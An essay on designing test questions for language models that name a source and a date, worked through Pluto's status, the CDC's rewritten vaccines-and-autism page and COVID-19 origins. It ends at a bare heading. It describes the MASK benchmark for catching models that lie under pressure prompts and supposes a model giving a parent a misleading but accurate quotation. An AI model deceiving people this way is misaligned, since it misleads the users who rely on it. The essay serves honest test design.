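# Test questions worded "according to source X as of date Y": what they make checkable and what they stop measuring

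## What it means to attribute and date a test question

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them fixed sets of questions and comparing the replies with recorded answers. Most of these questions are directly about the world, such as whether a claim is true or how large a number was. Some are about what a named organization said about the claim on a given date. Opinion surveys and forecasting contests also use this second kind of question, usually because the direct question has no answer that everyone would accept.

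A *plain item* is a test question that asks whether a claim is true without naming a source. An *attributed item* asks what a named source says about the claim. A *time-indexed item* specifies the date for which its answer must hold. An item can be both attributed and time-indexed. The *answer key* is the recorded correct answer and the evidence for it. The *reference date* is the date for which graders judge whether an answer is correct.

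### Why the answer key fails first

The need for a good answer key is clearest in tests of lying, because a mistaken model and a lying model can output the same false sentence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 examples meant to tell the two apart. Each has a proposition (say, about the US poverty rate in 2020), a recorded truth T, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model some reason to state a falsehood, and a set of neutral questions. The model's statement under pressure is S, and its answer to the neutral questions is its belief, B. If S differs from B and the model intends its reader to accept S, it has lied. If B differs from T, it is only wrong.

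To measure a model's belief, Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" when the replies conflict. In the following sections, *model belief* similarly means the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally and without pressure. It is a working measure of what the model holds true, and it does not settle whether a model believes things as people do.

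Comparing S with B requires no T in principle, but the test needs one in practice, because whoever writes a pressure prompt must know which answer is false in order to push the model towards it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring the tester to establish that an output is false even though the model knows the truth.

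B and S come out of the model, and a researcher who doubts them can ask again. T has to come from outside, so it is the first thing to fail when authorities disagree. Ren and colleagues deal with this by leaving out any example whose truth is subjective or widely debated. That keeps the key clean, at the price of dropping many of the topics on which one would most like to know whether a model is honest. (Even their poverty figure, 11.4%, depends on somebody's definition of poverty, though the item names nobody.)

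Casademunt and colleagues, by contrast, used an answer key with no source documents when they tested Chinese models on topics that their developers train them to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. To make the key, they had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each of 90 questions twenty times. They split the answers into single facts, had a further model check those facts, and kept the ones that appeared in at least three of the twenty answers. This left over 1,500 facts. Most are probably right, but a reader who disputes one can't check it against a document, because the only support for it is that two models agreed.

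Answer keys can also become outdated even when the question hasn't changed. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism, any key that relied on the old page lost its evidence.

### Pluto, asked four ways

The claim "Pluto is a planet" is a less heated example. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the worldwide professional body of astronomers, voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU, 2006). Pluto fails the last condition, so most graders would mark the claim "false" if it were given without a source or date.

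Some scientists and officials still dispute the decision that Pluto is not a planet. Science Focus reported in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* that over 300 planetary scientists signed a petition against the decision within five days. Alan Stern, a prominent critic, counts as a planet anything that is round under its own gravity and too light for nuclear fusion, which would give the solar system more than 100 planets, including our Moon. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate subcommittee that he was in the camp of "make Pluto a planet again", according to The Washington Times (2026). These critics could agree with their opponents about Pluto's mass and orbit, because the dispute is about what "planet" should mean. A grader who marks "true" as an error is therefore taking a side on the definition.

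With the source added, the question becomes "According to the IAU, is Pluto a planet?" Stern and his opponents can both answer no, because the IAU resolved that Pluto is a "dwarf planet" and that planets and dwarf planets are two distinct classes. But in 2005 the right answer was yes, and a model has very likely read text from before and after the resolution.

The question also needs a date, because the IAU's answer changed with the vote. As of 23 August 2006, the day before the vote, the answer is yes. The IAU's *The Status of Pluto* (1999), a statement its general secretary issued to quiet press reports of a demotion, refers to "the status of Pluto as the ninth planet" and denies that any responsible body of the union had proposed a change. As of 25 August 2006, the day after the vote, the answer is no, and the evidence is the announcement of the result. The preference of NASA's administrator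 doesn't affect either answer. The claim and the source are the same in both questions, so the different answers come from the date alone.

The day of the vote would be a poor choice of date because the union put out two press releases on 24 August. In one, the IAU (2006) presented an amended draft for the afternoon's voting, and the other gave the outcome. The evidence for 23 August is also weaker than it looks. The statement behind it was more than seven years old by then, and astronomers first attempted a formal definition only in 2006, as the union now explains in the IAU's *Pluto and the Developing Landscape of Our Solar System*. On 16 August, the IAU (2006) had published a newer document, a draft definition under which Pluto stayed a planet. The old statement and the draft agree about Pluto, so they give the same answer to this item, but they disagree about how many planets there are.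 The 1999 statement implies nine, the draft proposed twelve, and the resolution that passed left eight.

### The parts of a fully specified item

The complete question might read, "According to the resolutions that the IAU passed in Prague, as they stood on 25 August 2006, is Pluto a planet? Answer yes, no or not stated." Each of its five parts prevents a different failure.

- The source is the body or person whose position decides the answer. Leave it out and the item is plain again, or it only looks attributed. One question from Casademunt and colleagues asks how policies in Xinjiang have "reportedly" affected Uyghur cultural traditions. Reported by whom? An answer drawn from Chinese government reports would fit the wording, and their key would mark it false.
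- The document or edition separates a draft from a resolution, and an original from a retelling. Science Focus gives 411 as the number of people who voted on the definition of a planet. According to the IAU, nobody counted that vote, because the majority was so large. The figure 411 matches the total for a separate resolution on Pluto-class objects: 237 in favour, 157 against and 17 abstentions.
- The date keeps the answer from flipping when the source changes its mind. It helps only if graders can still see what the source said then, so a careful key includes a *snapshot*, a saved and dated copy of the page or dataset.
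- The claim has to be precise enough for a reader to hold it against the document. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films. Does it support the claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes? Only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy and who assumes theatrical editions throughout.
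- The form of answer tells graders what counts as a reply. If a model writes "Pluto is a dwarf planet", ordinary English suggests a kind of planet, and a grader might reasonably take it for a yes. Under the 2006 resolutions it is a no. A bare choice of yes or no also has no place for a source that never addressed the matter.

### What "according to" commits a speaker to

Linguists have worked out the meaning of the phrase in some detail. On the analysis of Kaufmann and Kaufmann, in *Talking about Sources*, "according to S, p" is true if and only if the content of S entails p. Picture every way the world could be that fits what S said. If p holds in all of them, then p is so according to S. Their analysis leaves time out, but a date is easy to add:

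"According to S at time t, p" is true exactly when Content(S, t) ⊆ p,

where Content(S, t) is the set of possible worlds that fit what S had said by t, and p is the set of worlds in which the claim is true. The actual world need not belong to Content(S, t), since sources make mistakes. "According to S at time t, p" can therefore be true while p is false.

A speaker can attribute a claim to a source and openly doubt it. Kaufmann and Kaufmann discuss a contrast between "according to" and "given" that the linguist Angelika Kratzer had noticed. Someone who says that, according to a newspaper article, Mary won re-election can add that it wouldn't be surprising if she hadn't, because the paper always reads too much into exit polls. Someone who says "given the article, Mary must have been re-elected" can't add that without contradiction, because "given" commits the speaker to the claim.

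Under this definition, if S never addressed p, neither p nor its opposite follows from what S said, so a "no" to "according to S, p?" doesn't mean that S denied p. A third answer option can distinguish silence from denial. If S contradicted itself, no possible world fits everything it said, so the set of worlds that fit is empty. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, both p and its opposite then count as true according to S. Naming a single document as the source makes contradiction less likely, though one page can still contain two incompatible statements.

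Attributing and dating a question improves its *scorability*, the degree to which independent graders using the stated evidence would mark the same answer correct. A grader has to decide only whether the IAU resolution entails that Pluto is a planet, not whether Pluto is one. Rashkin and colleagues built a method for checking machine-written text that relies on the same kind of decision. Their annotators ask whether they would affirm "According to P, s", where P is a passage and s is a sentence interpreted relative to a time t. They don't judge whether s is true, and the quality of the source is treated as a separate matter. Five annotators rated each example, with moderate to high agreement. This is decent evidence for scorability, but the annotators had the passage in front of them. Graders who must first find out which IAU document the question means will probably agree less often.

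Wording a question this way reduces its *validity*, which is how far it measures what the test is meant to measure. Stern could answer "no" to the item for 25 August 2006 and still believe that Pluto is a planet. A model that calls Pluto a planet when asked neutrally could also answer "no". A correct answer shows only *source recall*, meaning knowledge of what a source said, whether or not one thinks it true. Because the right answer doesn't depend on whether p is true, the grader's opinion of p can't affect the score, but the score can't reflect the model's opinion of p either.

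A grader also can't tell the model's opinion from the tone of its reply. Ziegeler (2023), in *According to NP*, traced the phrase "according to" through three historical collections of English texts and found that it often leaves unclear whether the speaker endorses the claim. A model that writes "according to the IAU, Pluto is not a planet" may be agreeing with the claim, doubting it or just reporting it.

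How much this matters depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to measure knowledge of what scientific bodies have decided, the attributed item loses nothing. It can even detect a lie. Suppose a model, asked neutrally, answers that the IAU recognises eight planets, then under pressure tells a reader that the IAU recognises nine. By the definition of Ren and colleagues, it has lied about the IAU. The attributed item doesn't test whether the model would also misstate what it believes about Pluto.

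*Paired items*, the same claim asked once as a plain item and once as an attributed item, can recover some of the lost information. They also help expose *task confusion*, which is answering whether a claim is true when the question was whether someone believes or says it. A model that answers "no" for 23 August 2006 may lack information about the IAU's position that day, or it may have that information but have defaulted to answering the plain question.

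### Two readings of "as of"

The words "as of" are ambiguous, though the ambiguity happens not to affect the Pluto item. "According to the IAU as of August 2006" can mean either what the IAU said in August 2006 or what it says now about how things stood then.

The question of whether, as of August 2006, any known object beyond Neptune was larger than Pluto has two answers, depending on whether it is about what the source said then or what was true then. In the draft release of that month, the president of the IAU spoke of recently discovered objects "comparable to and larger than Pluto", so the answer on the first reading is yes. The IAU now states that images from the New Horizons flyby in 2015 showed Pluto to be wider than Eris, its main rival, and so the largest object in that region. Pluto's size had not changed since 2006, so the answer on the second reading is no. Revised job figures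 can also give two answers for the same month, the number published on the day of release and the number in today's tables.

The second reading also needs its own date, because "now" depends on when the question is read. The time t in Rashkin and colleagues' test fixes the meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", but it doesn't record which version of a page the annotator had open, so it doesn't supply that date. A question writer can force either reading by specifying when the source makes the statement. "What did the IAU say on 16 August 2006?" forces the first reading, and "What does the IAU's page, as saved on 1 December 2026, state about August 2006?" forces the second.

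## The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The CDC, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is the US government's main public health agency. For years it told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it replaced that page with a new one, where it called this assurance "not an evidence-based claim", and in July 2026 it edited the new page. Unlike the argument over Pluto, which was about what a word should mean, this dispute is about a fact. Researchers have checked it in studies of millions of people, and the evidence did not change when the CDC changed its page.

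### Three versions of the page

Until late on 19 November 2025, the page stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and that no vaccine ingredient was linked to it either, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. A printout of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), made on 7 August 2025, has the same statement about ingredients and gives the page's date as 30 December 2024.

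The new version kept the title. It opens with the CDC's claim that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence, because no study has ruled out a role for infant vaccines. The CDC added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that its old statement had violated the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of what they publish. CBS News reported that political appointees made the change on the orders of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., without involving the CDC's own experts on the subject.

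The page kept one old sentence, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", as a heading, but with an asterisk added. According to the footnote, the heading "has not been removed due to an agreement with the chair" of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a physician and Louisiana Republican who cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation. Cassidy said in February 2025 that Kennedy had pledged to leave the CDC's statements on vaccines and autism in place (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

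In July 2026 Cassidy's committee was considering another nomination, Erica Schwartz's to direct the CDC. The agency rewrote the footnote, and Cassidy announced his support for her on 23 July (Etzel, 2026, *Bill Cassidy backs Trump CDC nominee despite misgivings*). The new footnote no longer mentions the agreement. It reads "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" and says an update will follow when reliable new evidence arrives. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that nothing else on the page changed, and the texts of copies from April and September 2026 differ only in the footnote. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" but told CNN that the wording left on the page was "almost an insult to the American people". Schwartz had recently been confirmed by 11 August, according to Raw Story's *New Trump appointee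 barreling toward crisis after just a week* (2026).

The 5 September 2026 copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* therefore still opens by disputing the old claim and still has a heading that states it, but no longer explains why the heading is there.

### The evidence on the claim itself

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, responded to the November page within a day. Its president, Susan Kressly, called the conclusion that there is no link between vaccines and autism "clear and unambiguous", HealthDay reported. In a statement quoted by Pharmacy Times, the academy counted more than 40 studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. In a much shorter defence of the page, HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon said the site now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". He didn't respond to questions about who had made the change,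 according to Axios (2025).

Some of the largest studies come from Denmark, where national registers let researchers compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. One from 2002 covered about 537,000 children and one from 2019 about 657,000. Neither found more autism among children who had received the MMR vaccine, against measles, mumps and rubella. In the 2019 study, vaccinated children had 0.93 times the risk of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The CDC objects on its new page that such studies are observational and that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. Both points are true, but for the schedule to matter, MMR would have to cause autism only in combination with something in the American schedule. The page's only support for this is a hypothesis about aluminium in other vaccines.

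The CDC's page is better supported on those other vaccines. It quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A 2021 government review found no new studies of that link. These quotations are accurate, and researchers have studied MMR far more than the other vaccines. But "inadequate" meant that the reviewers had almost no evidence to assess, and a lack of studies is not evidence of harm.

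The new page also leaves out two sets of evidence that the agency used to cite. An archived copy of the CDC's *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism* from January 2017 describes a study that added up the antigens (the substances in a vaccine that provoke an immune response) from all the vaccines children received in their first two years. The total was the same for children with and without autism. The 2017 page also mentions nine studies since 2003 that found no link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The new page does cite a more recent Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, with about 1.2 million children. The CDC acknowledges that the study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. It then picks out a raised figure for Asperger's syndrome from the supplementary tables, although a few raised figures will appear by chance in any large enough set of subgroups.

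The new page relies heavily on the phrase "not ruled out". Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told reporters that researchers can't do a study to show that one thing does not cause another, though a "mountain of studies" clears vaccines. "Studies have not ruled it out" would hold for almost any suspected cause of almost any condition, so it gives a parent no particular reason to suspect vaccines. Kennedy's own research programme had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). The answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" is still "no", as it was before the CDC rewrote its page.

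### One question in four versions

Suppose a test writer wants to use this claim and tries four wordings:

- Plain: "Do vaccines cause autism?"
- Agency only: "According to the CDC, do vaccines cause autism?"
- Agency and date: "According to the CDC as of 20 November 2025, do vaccines cause autism?"
- Saved page: "According to the CDC's page 'Autism and Vaccines', in the copy saved on 5 September 2026, do vaccines cause autism?"

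The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not stated" for the attributed versions, with "not known" replacing "not stated" for the plain one. The table gives the correct answers for each period, with the date in the two dated versions changed to fall within that period.

| Version | Before 19 November 2025 | From 20 November 2025 | After the July 2026 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | No |
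| Agency only | No | "No" or "not stated", depending on the page | "No" or "not stated", depending on the page |
| Agency and date | No | "No" or "not stated", depending on the page | "No" or "not stated", depending on the page |
| Saved page | No | Not stated | Not stated |

Even if one ignores the split answers, a grader cannot tell from the agency-only version which column to use. A writer who recorded "no" in October 2025 had a correct answer key for about a month. After that, a grader could not tell from a "no" whether the model's training data ended before the change, whether it had read a different CDC page, or whether it was giving its own view of vaccines.

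Adding a date to the question selects the column, and 18 November 2025 is precise enough to do that. 19 November would be a bad choice because the new text went up late that day. The date of the change is also easy to get wrong. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* (2025) puts it on "Wednesday, November 18", but that Wednesday was the 19th. An answer key that relied on this date would be wrong for the 18th, the last full day of the old text.

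### Why an agency and a date were not enough

From 20 November the dated version has two defensible answers, because the CDC had changed one page and left others alone. Newser's *CDC Makes Big Change to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) reports that NBC News found a CDC page for parents that still described studies as showing "no relationship" between vaccines and autism. This was probably "About vaccines for your children", which Fitch (2025), in *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism*, lists with an update date of August 2024. OrthoAtlanta's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* reports that other pages of the CDC and of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also belongs to HHS, still denied a link. Since the parents' page and the autism page were both live on the right day, a grader could mark either "no" or "not stated" correct, depending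 on which of the two they checked.

A test writer checking this item in October 2025 would have found nothing wrong with it. The agency's pages on the subject agreed then, so it didn't matter which one a grader opened. The item already failed to specify which page to use, but this only became noticeable when the pages disagreed.

The definition of "according to" from Kaufmann and Kaufmann's analysis doesn't fix the test question. If studies show no relationship, they have ruled one out, so no possible world fits both the parents' page and the new autism page. Every claim then counts as true according to the CDC, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. A writer could avoid this with a rule that the newest page prevails, or the most specific one. Both rules seem sensible and favour the autism page, but a model can't be expected to guess which rule the graders will use.

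Naming a larger body makes the answer less clear. A question worded "according to HHS" also covers the FDA's pages. One worded "according to the US government as of August 2026" also covers the president, who publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism when he issued an order to reduce them. His statement would support "yes", although the order itself doesn't mention autism, as Seitz and Armour point out. A search of the HHS website also turns up a formal request in which Larson objects to the new CDC page claim by claim and asks HHS to correct it. HHS hosts the request, but the position in it is Larson's.

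Naming one page in the question removes the conflict between pages, but the heading remains a problem. The heading and the text below it are logically consistent, because vaccines could be harmless even if the studies fall short of proving it. A literal-minded grader who counts the heading as something the CDC said therefore gets "no", while a grader who disregards the heading gets "not stated".

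The November footnote gave graders a good reason to disregard the heading. An agreement with a senator explains why the CDC displayed the heading but is no evidence that the agency stood by it. The July edit removed that reason. The new footnote is also consistent with the heading, since people can know that something isn't a cause of autism without knowing what the causes are. A reader who saw only the heading and the footnote could now take them for a claim with a mild caveat. The edit therefore made "no" somewhat easier to defend, even though it left the main text unchanged.

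"Not stated" is still the better answer, because further down the page the CDC writes that it broke the law when it claimed that vaccines do not cause autism, and that it "is now correcting the statement". This means the CDC no longer makes that claim, regardless of the heading. But a grader has to read well into the page to find this, and two graders in a hurry could easily disagree. The answer key should quote the sentence, or the question should specify the text below the headings.

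If the only goal is for graders to agree, a safer question is "According to this page, is 'vaccines do not cause autism' an evidence-based claim?" The answer is "no" in both later versions, almost word for word. But the question is about the CDC's opinion of that claim, not about whether vaccines cause autism.

### What a saved copy can prove

The CDC overwrote the old answer, so a link to the live page would not have been evidence for it. When Pharmacy Times consulted the sources for its article on 20 November, it already had to cite a restored copy on a website outside the agency for the earlier text.

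The title doesn't identify a version either. The copy from January 2017 is titled "Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism", and an archived copy from December 2020 has the current title, *Autism and Vaccines*. The text still denied a link after that change, so the answer stayed the same. The November 2025 revision reversed the message but kept the title.

An answer key needs both the date of a saved copy's text and the date the copy was made. The printout of the old page dates the text to 30 December 2024 and the printing to 7 August 2025, and the printing date shows what a visitor saw in August. The printout doesn't show what the page said after that, so for 18 November 2025 a grader also needs a report, such as the one from CIDRAP News, that the wording stayed up until the evening of 19 November. The copies from April and September 2026 show that the footnote changed at some point between them, and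 news coverage places the edit in July. A question about whether the page mentions an agreement with a Senate committee chair therefore needs a more precise date than "according to the CDC in 2026", because the correct answer is yes for the April copy and no for the September one.

The reports that other CDC pages still denied a link between vaccines and autism are from November 2025. Anyone writing a question about the agency's overall position in August 2026 would have to check whether those pages still denied it, and save copies of them too.

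### What a correct answer is worth

Of the attributed versions, only the one that refers to a saved page still works after the change, and it is a poor substitute for the plain question. A model that has learned the research but has never seen the new page will probably answer "no" and be marked wrong. A model that has learned the new page's content and treats the matter as open will answer "not stated" and be marked right. If the test is meant to measure how accurate a model is about vaccines, it ranks the two models in the wrong order. Paired items would reveal this, because the second model would get the plain question wrong.

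For example, the CDC cites a study on the page that found a threefold risk of parent-reported autism among newborns who received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month, and describes it as having "met criteria for reliability" in a 2014 government review. The study's publisher retracted it in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws, but the citation remained after the July edit, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. A question about what the page reports would have a definite answer, but a model would be marked correct for repeating a retracted finding.

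In a test of lying, an accurate quotation can also mislead. Suppose a pressure prompt pushes a model to discourage a parent from vaccinating, and the model replies that, according to the CDC, studies haven't ruled out a link with autism. That reports the page correctly, but if the model believes vaccines don't cause autism, it has chosen a true statement that will give the parent a false impression. A grader who checks only the quotation will find no fault with the answer.

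Choosing a different source would change the answer without changing the evidence. With the wording "according to the American Academy of Pediatrics as of 20 November 2025", the answer is "no". A test writer would most likely have picked the CDC for its authority, but the item would keep rewarding models for knowing what the CDC had published even if the agency lost that authority. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reported that by August 2026 many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information.

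A question about the CDC's position is still useful for testing whether a model keeps up with official guidance or can tell a parent what changed. But it is a poor replacement for asking directly whether vaccines cause autism. The direct question already had a well-supported answer, and its answer key could have cited the Danish studies and the reviews without the question naming an agency. The same approach wouldn't work for a claim such as the origin of COVID-19, where the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the question.

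## The origin of COVID-19, on which agencies disagree

Scientists and governments still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. One account is that the virus (SARS-CoV-2) passed to people from an infected animal, which specialists call a zoonotic or natural origin. The other is that somebody caught it through research on viruses, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where the first known cluster of cases appeared in December 2019. Several official bodies have taken conflicting positions. The direct question about the virus's origin has no settled answer, unlike the direct question about vaccines and autism, whose answer stayed the same when the CDC changed its page.

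### What each body has concluded

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has published counts of how many favour each explanation. In August 2021, according to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which sits within ODNI, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three couldn't decide.

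Since then, two undecided agencies have come to favour a laboratory origin, while the number favouring a natural origin has stayed the same. ODNI (2023) listed the Department of Energy alongside the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in its June 2023 report, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) joined them in January 2025. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that a council memo of 17 January 2025 still listed four agencies and the council as favouring a natural origin. The nonprofit newsroom got the memo by suing ODNI.

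| Body | Origin it favours | Stated confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural | Low (in 2021) | August 2021; same position in January 2025 |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate | 2021 |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low | Early 2023 |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low | January 2025 |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None | June 2023 |
| White House web page | Laboratory | None; the title presents it as the truth | April 2025 |
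| WHO advisory group | Natural | None; "weight of available evidence" | June 2025 |

The CIA changed its assessment without new intelligence. CBS News reported that the agency did the analysis at the Biden administration's request, and that President Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released it on 25 January 2025, two days after he took office.

The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", lacks the CIA's caution. An extract reposted on the forum Free Republic (yesthatjallen, 2026, *Lab Leak*) gives five arguments, one of which is that researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill with COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019. Two years before the White House page, the intelligence agencies had judged that these illnesses neither support nor refute either hypothesis.

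The World Health Organization (WHO) gave the question to a panel of 27 independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). On 27 June 2025, the panel reported that "the weight of available evidence" suggests spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). It couldn't rule out a laboratory accident (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). Later, 23 of the panel's original members wrote in Nature that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (*COVID’s origins*).

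No agency appears to have formally changed its position since January 2025, but ODNI's language has changed a good deal. On 18 June 2026, ODNI issued a press release about US funding for research in Wuhan. The summary in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes this research as "now widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak but does not identify who holds that view. A 2020 assessment, one of the documents ODNI declassified that day, stopped short of concluding that a leak had happened, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. Other records remain secret, and Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reported in late November that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's reasons for withholding them.

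### Why "true" and "false" are both bad keys

If a test asks whether "COVID-19 came from a laboratory" is true or false, marking either answer correct would require evidence that nobody has made public. In 2021 the agencies named two discoveries that could allow a firmer answer: exactly how a person first caught the virus from an animal, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory was handling the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Two years later they still had no indication that the Wuhan institute had held such a virus. WHO has asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on biosafety in the city's laboratories. China had supplied none of this when SAGO reported.

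The published science favours an animal origin, so "false" is a better guess than "true" for the claim that the virus came from a lab. But a guess isn't good enough for an answer key, because a grader who uses it will mark some models wrong for an answer that may turn out to be right.

The word "laboratory" is ambiguous too. ODNI's 2023 report counts incidents during "research-related sampling activities" as laboratory-associated. That would include a scientist catching an unaltered virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, even though the virus had never been inside a laboratory. Graders who knew exactly what had happened could still disagree about whether to mark the statement true. To many people, "lab leak" also suggests an engineered virus, which almost all the agencies reject, or a weapon, which all of them reject.

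If the plain item offers "not known" as a third answer, that answer can be defended as correct. The White House would presumably object, but the title of its page, "The True Origins", is not evidence. The item would then test whether a model recognises that the question is open, and a model that strongly favours one origin could still answer correctly.

### Items that can be marked

Attributed items can ask for more than "not known". Three that work are:

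- "In the statement that the CIA released on 25 January 2025, which origin did it assess as more likely, and with what confidence?" The key is a research-related origin, with low confidence.
- "In the ODNI report declassified on 23 June 2023, which agencies judged that the virus most likely first reached people through a laboratory-associated incident?" The key is the Department of Energy and the FBI.
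- "In the report that SAGO published on 27 June 2025, which hypothesis did the group consider best supported?" The key is spillover from animals. The evidence is SAGO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), and The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) quotes the sentence.

The SAGO item would be worse if it named WHO as the source. When the panel reported that it leaned towards an animal origin, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The two statements are compatible, but a grader who relied on Tedros's statement would expect a different answer from one who relied on the panel's.

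The CIA item names a published statement because the agency's change of position can be dated in more than one way. James Erdman, a CIA officer, dates it to November 2024 in sworn testimony that Senators Paul and Johnson forwarded to the agency's director (Paul, Johnson and Erdman, 2026). The council's memo recorded the change on 17 January 2025, and the public learned of it on 25 January. A question worded "according to the CIA as of 1 January 2025" therefore has the answer "undecided" based on the public record, even though the agency's internal position was already "laboratory" if Erdman is right.

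An item on the FBI's confidence level is hard to support. The 2021 summary gives the level as "moderate" but attributes it only to "one IC element" (one member of the intelligence community). The 2023 report names the FBI but omits confidence levels. The answer key should therefore cite both documents and a source that connects them, such as ProPublica's report that the FBI reached its conclusion with moderate confidence. The item's as-of date should also be before 2025, because the January memo mentions that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments, and ODNI blacked out which ones.

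### What goes wrong without the confidence level

A shorter item could be "According to the CIA as of February 2025, did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?", with "yes" as the key. That key is wrong under Kaufmann and Kaufmann's definition of "according to", because the CIA stated that both origins remained plausible, and a laboratory origin doesn't follow from that. The right answer is "not stated".

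Adding "according to the CIA" to the question "Was a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one?" fixes its logic and makes "yes" correct, but the answer still gives readers the wrong idea. An agency can call an origin "more likely" if it puts the chance at 51%. "Low confidence" describes the evidence behind that judgment and suggests that it is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", according to Fortune (2025). Confidence doesn't measure likelihood, so a grader can't convert "moderate confidence" into a 60% chance of a leak, or "low confidence" into 30%.

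Leaving out the agencies' confidence levels matters most in a test of honesty. A model pressed to argue for the laboratory account could write that the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA all favour it. That is accurate, and a grader whose answer key records only which side each agency took would pass it. If the key also records that two of the agencies have low confidence and the third has moderate confidence, the grader can see what the model left out. Marking side and confidence separately helps, because a model may have learned which way the CIA leans but not how weakly.

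### How the choice of source tilts a test

A test can favour one side even if every answer in its key is correct. Suppose a test has five questions, on the positions of the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA, and on the White House page and ODNI's press release of June 2026. The answer to all five is "laboratory". A second test asks about SAGO, the article by its members in Nature, and the National Intelligence Council, and every answer is "animals". A model that ignored the sources and always answered "laboratory" would get full marks on the first test and none on the second. The first test would also favour a model that had merely absorbed the Trump administration's position, since the administration promotes the laboratory account.

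Combining the two sets mostly fixes this. A model can no longer get full marks by always giving the same answer, and has to match each body to its conclusion. But the writer still decides which bodies to include, and an obvious rule, one item for each agency that ODNI names, would misrepresent the split because the 2023 report doesn't name the four agencies that favour a natural origin. By January 2025 the rule would have produced three items with the answer "laboratory" and, if the writer remembered the council, one with the answer "natural". In fact, three bodies favoured a laboratory origin and five favoured a natural one.

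A single question about the whole split avoids the problem: "According to the 2023 report, how many agencies, counting the National Intelligence Council, favoured each origin, and how many were undecided?" The answer is five for a natural origin, two for a laboratory origin and two undecided. Including every body on a list someone else drew up is also safer than picking bodies after seeing their conclusions.

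Even the full list covers only intelligence agencies. ODNI attributes much of their disagreement to how they weigh intelligence reporting against scientific publications, and a panel of scientists will weigh them differently. A careful writer would include both intelligence agencies and scientific panels and report the scores for each separately.

Counting the agencies that hold a view also doesn't give the probability that it is correct, because the agencies share much of their evidence and an official position can hide a close internal argument. Erdman testified that the council's position rested on a five-to-one vote in a single office, and that in 2023 CIA managers overruled a majority of their own analysts, who favoured a leak. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but if he is even partly right, we can learn rather little about the virus by counting agencies.

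### Wikipedia's rule for when to attribute

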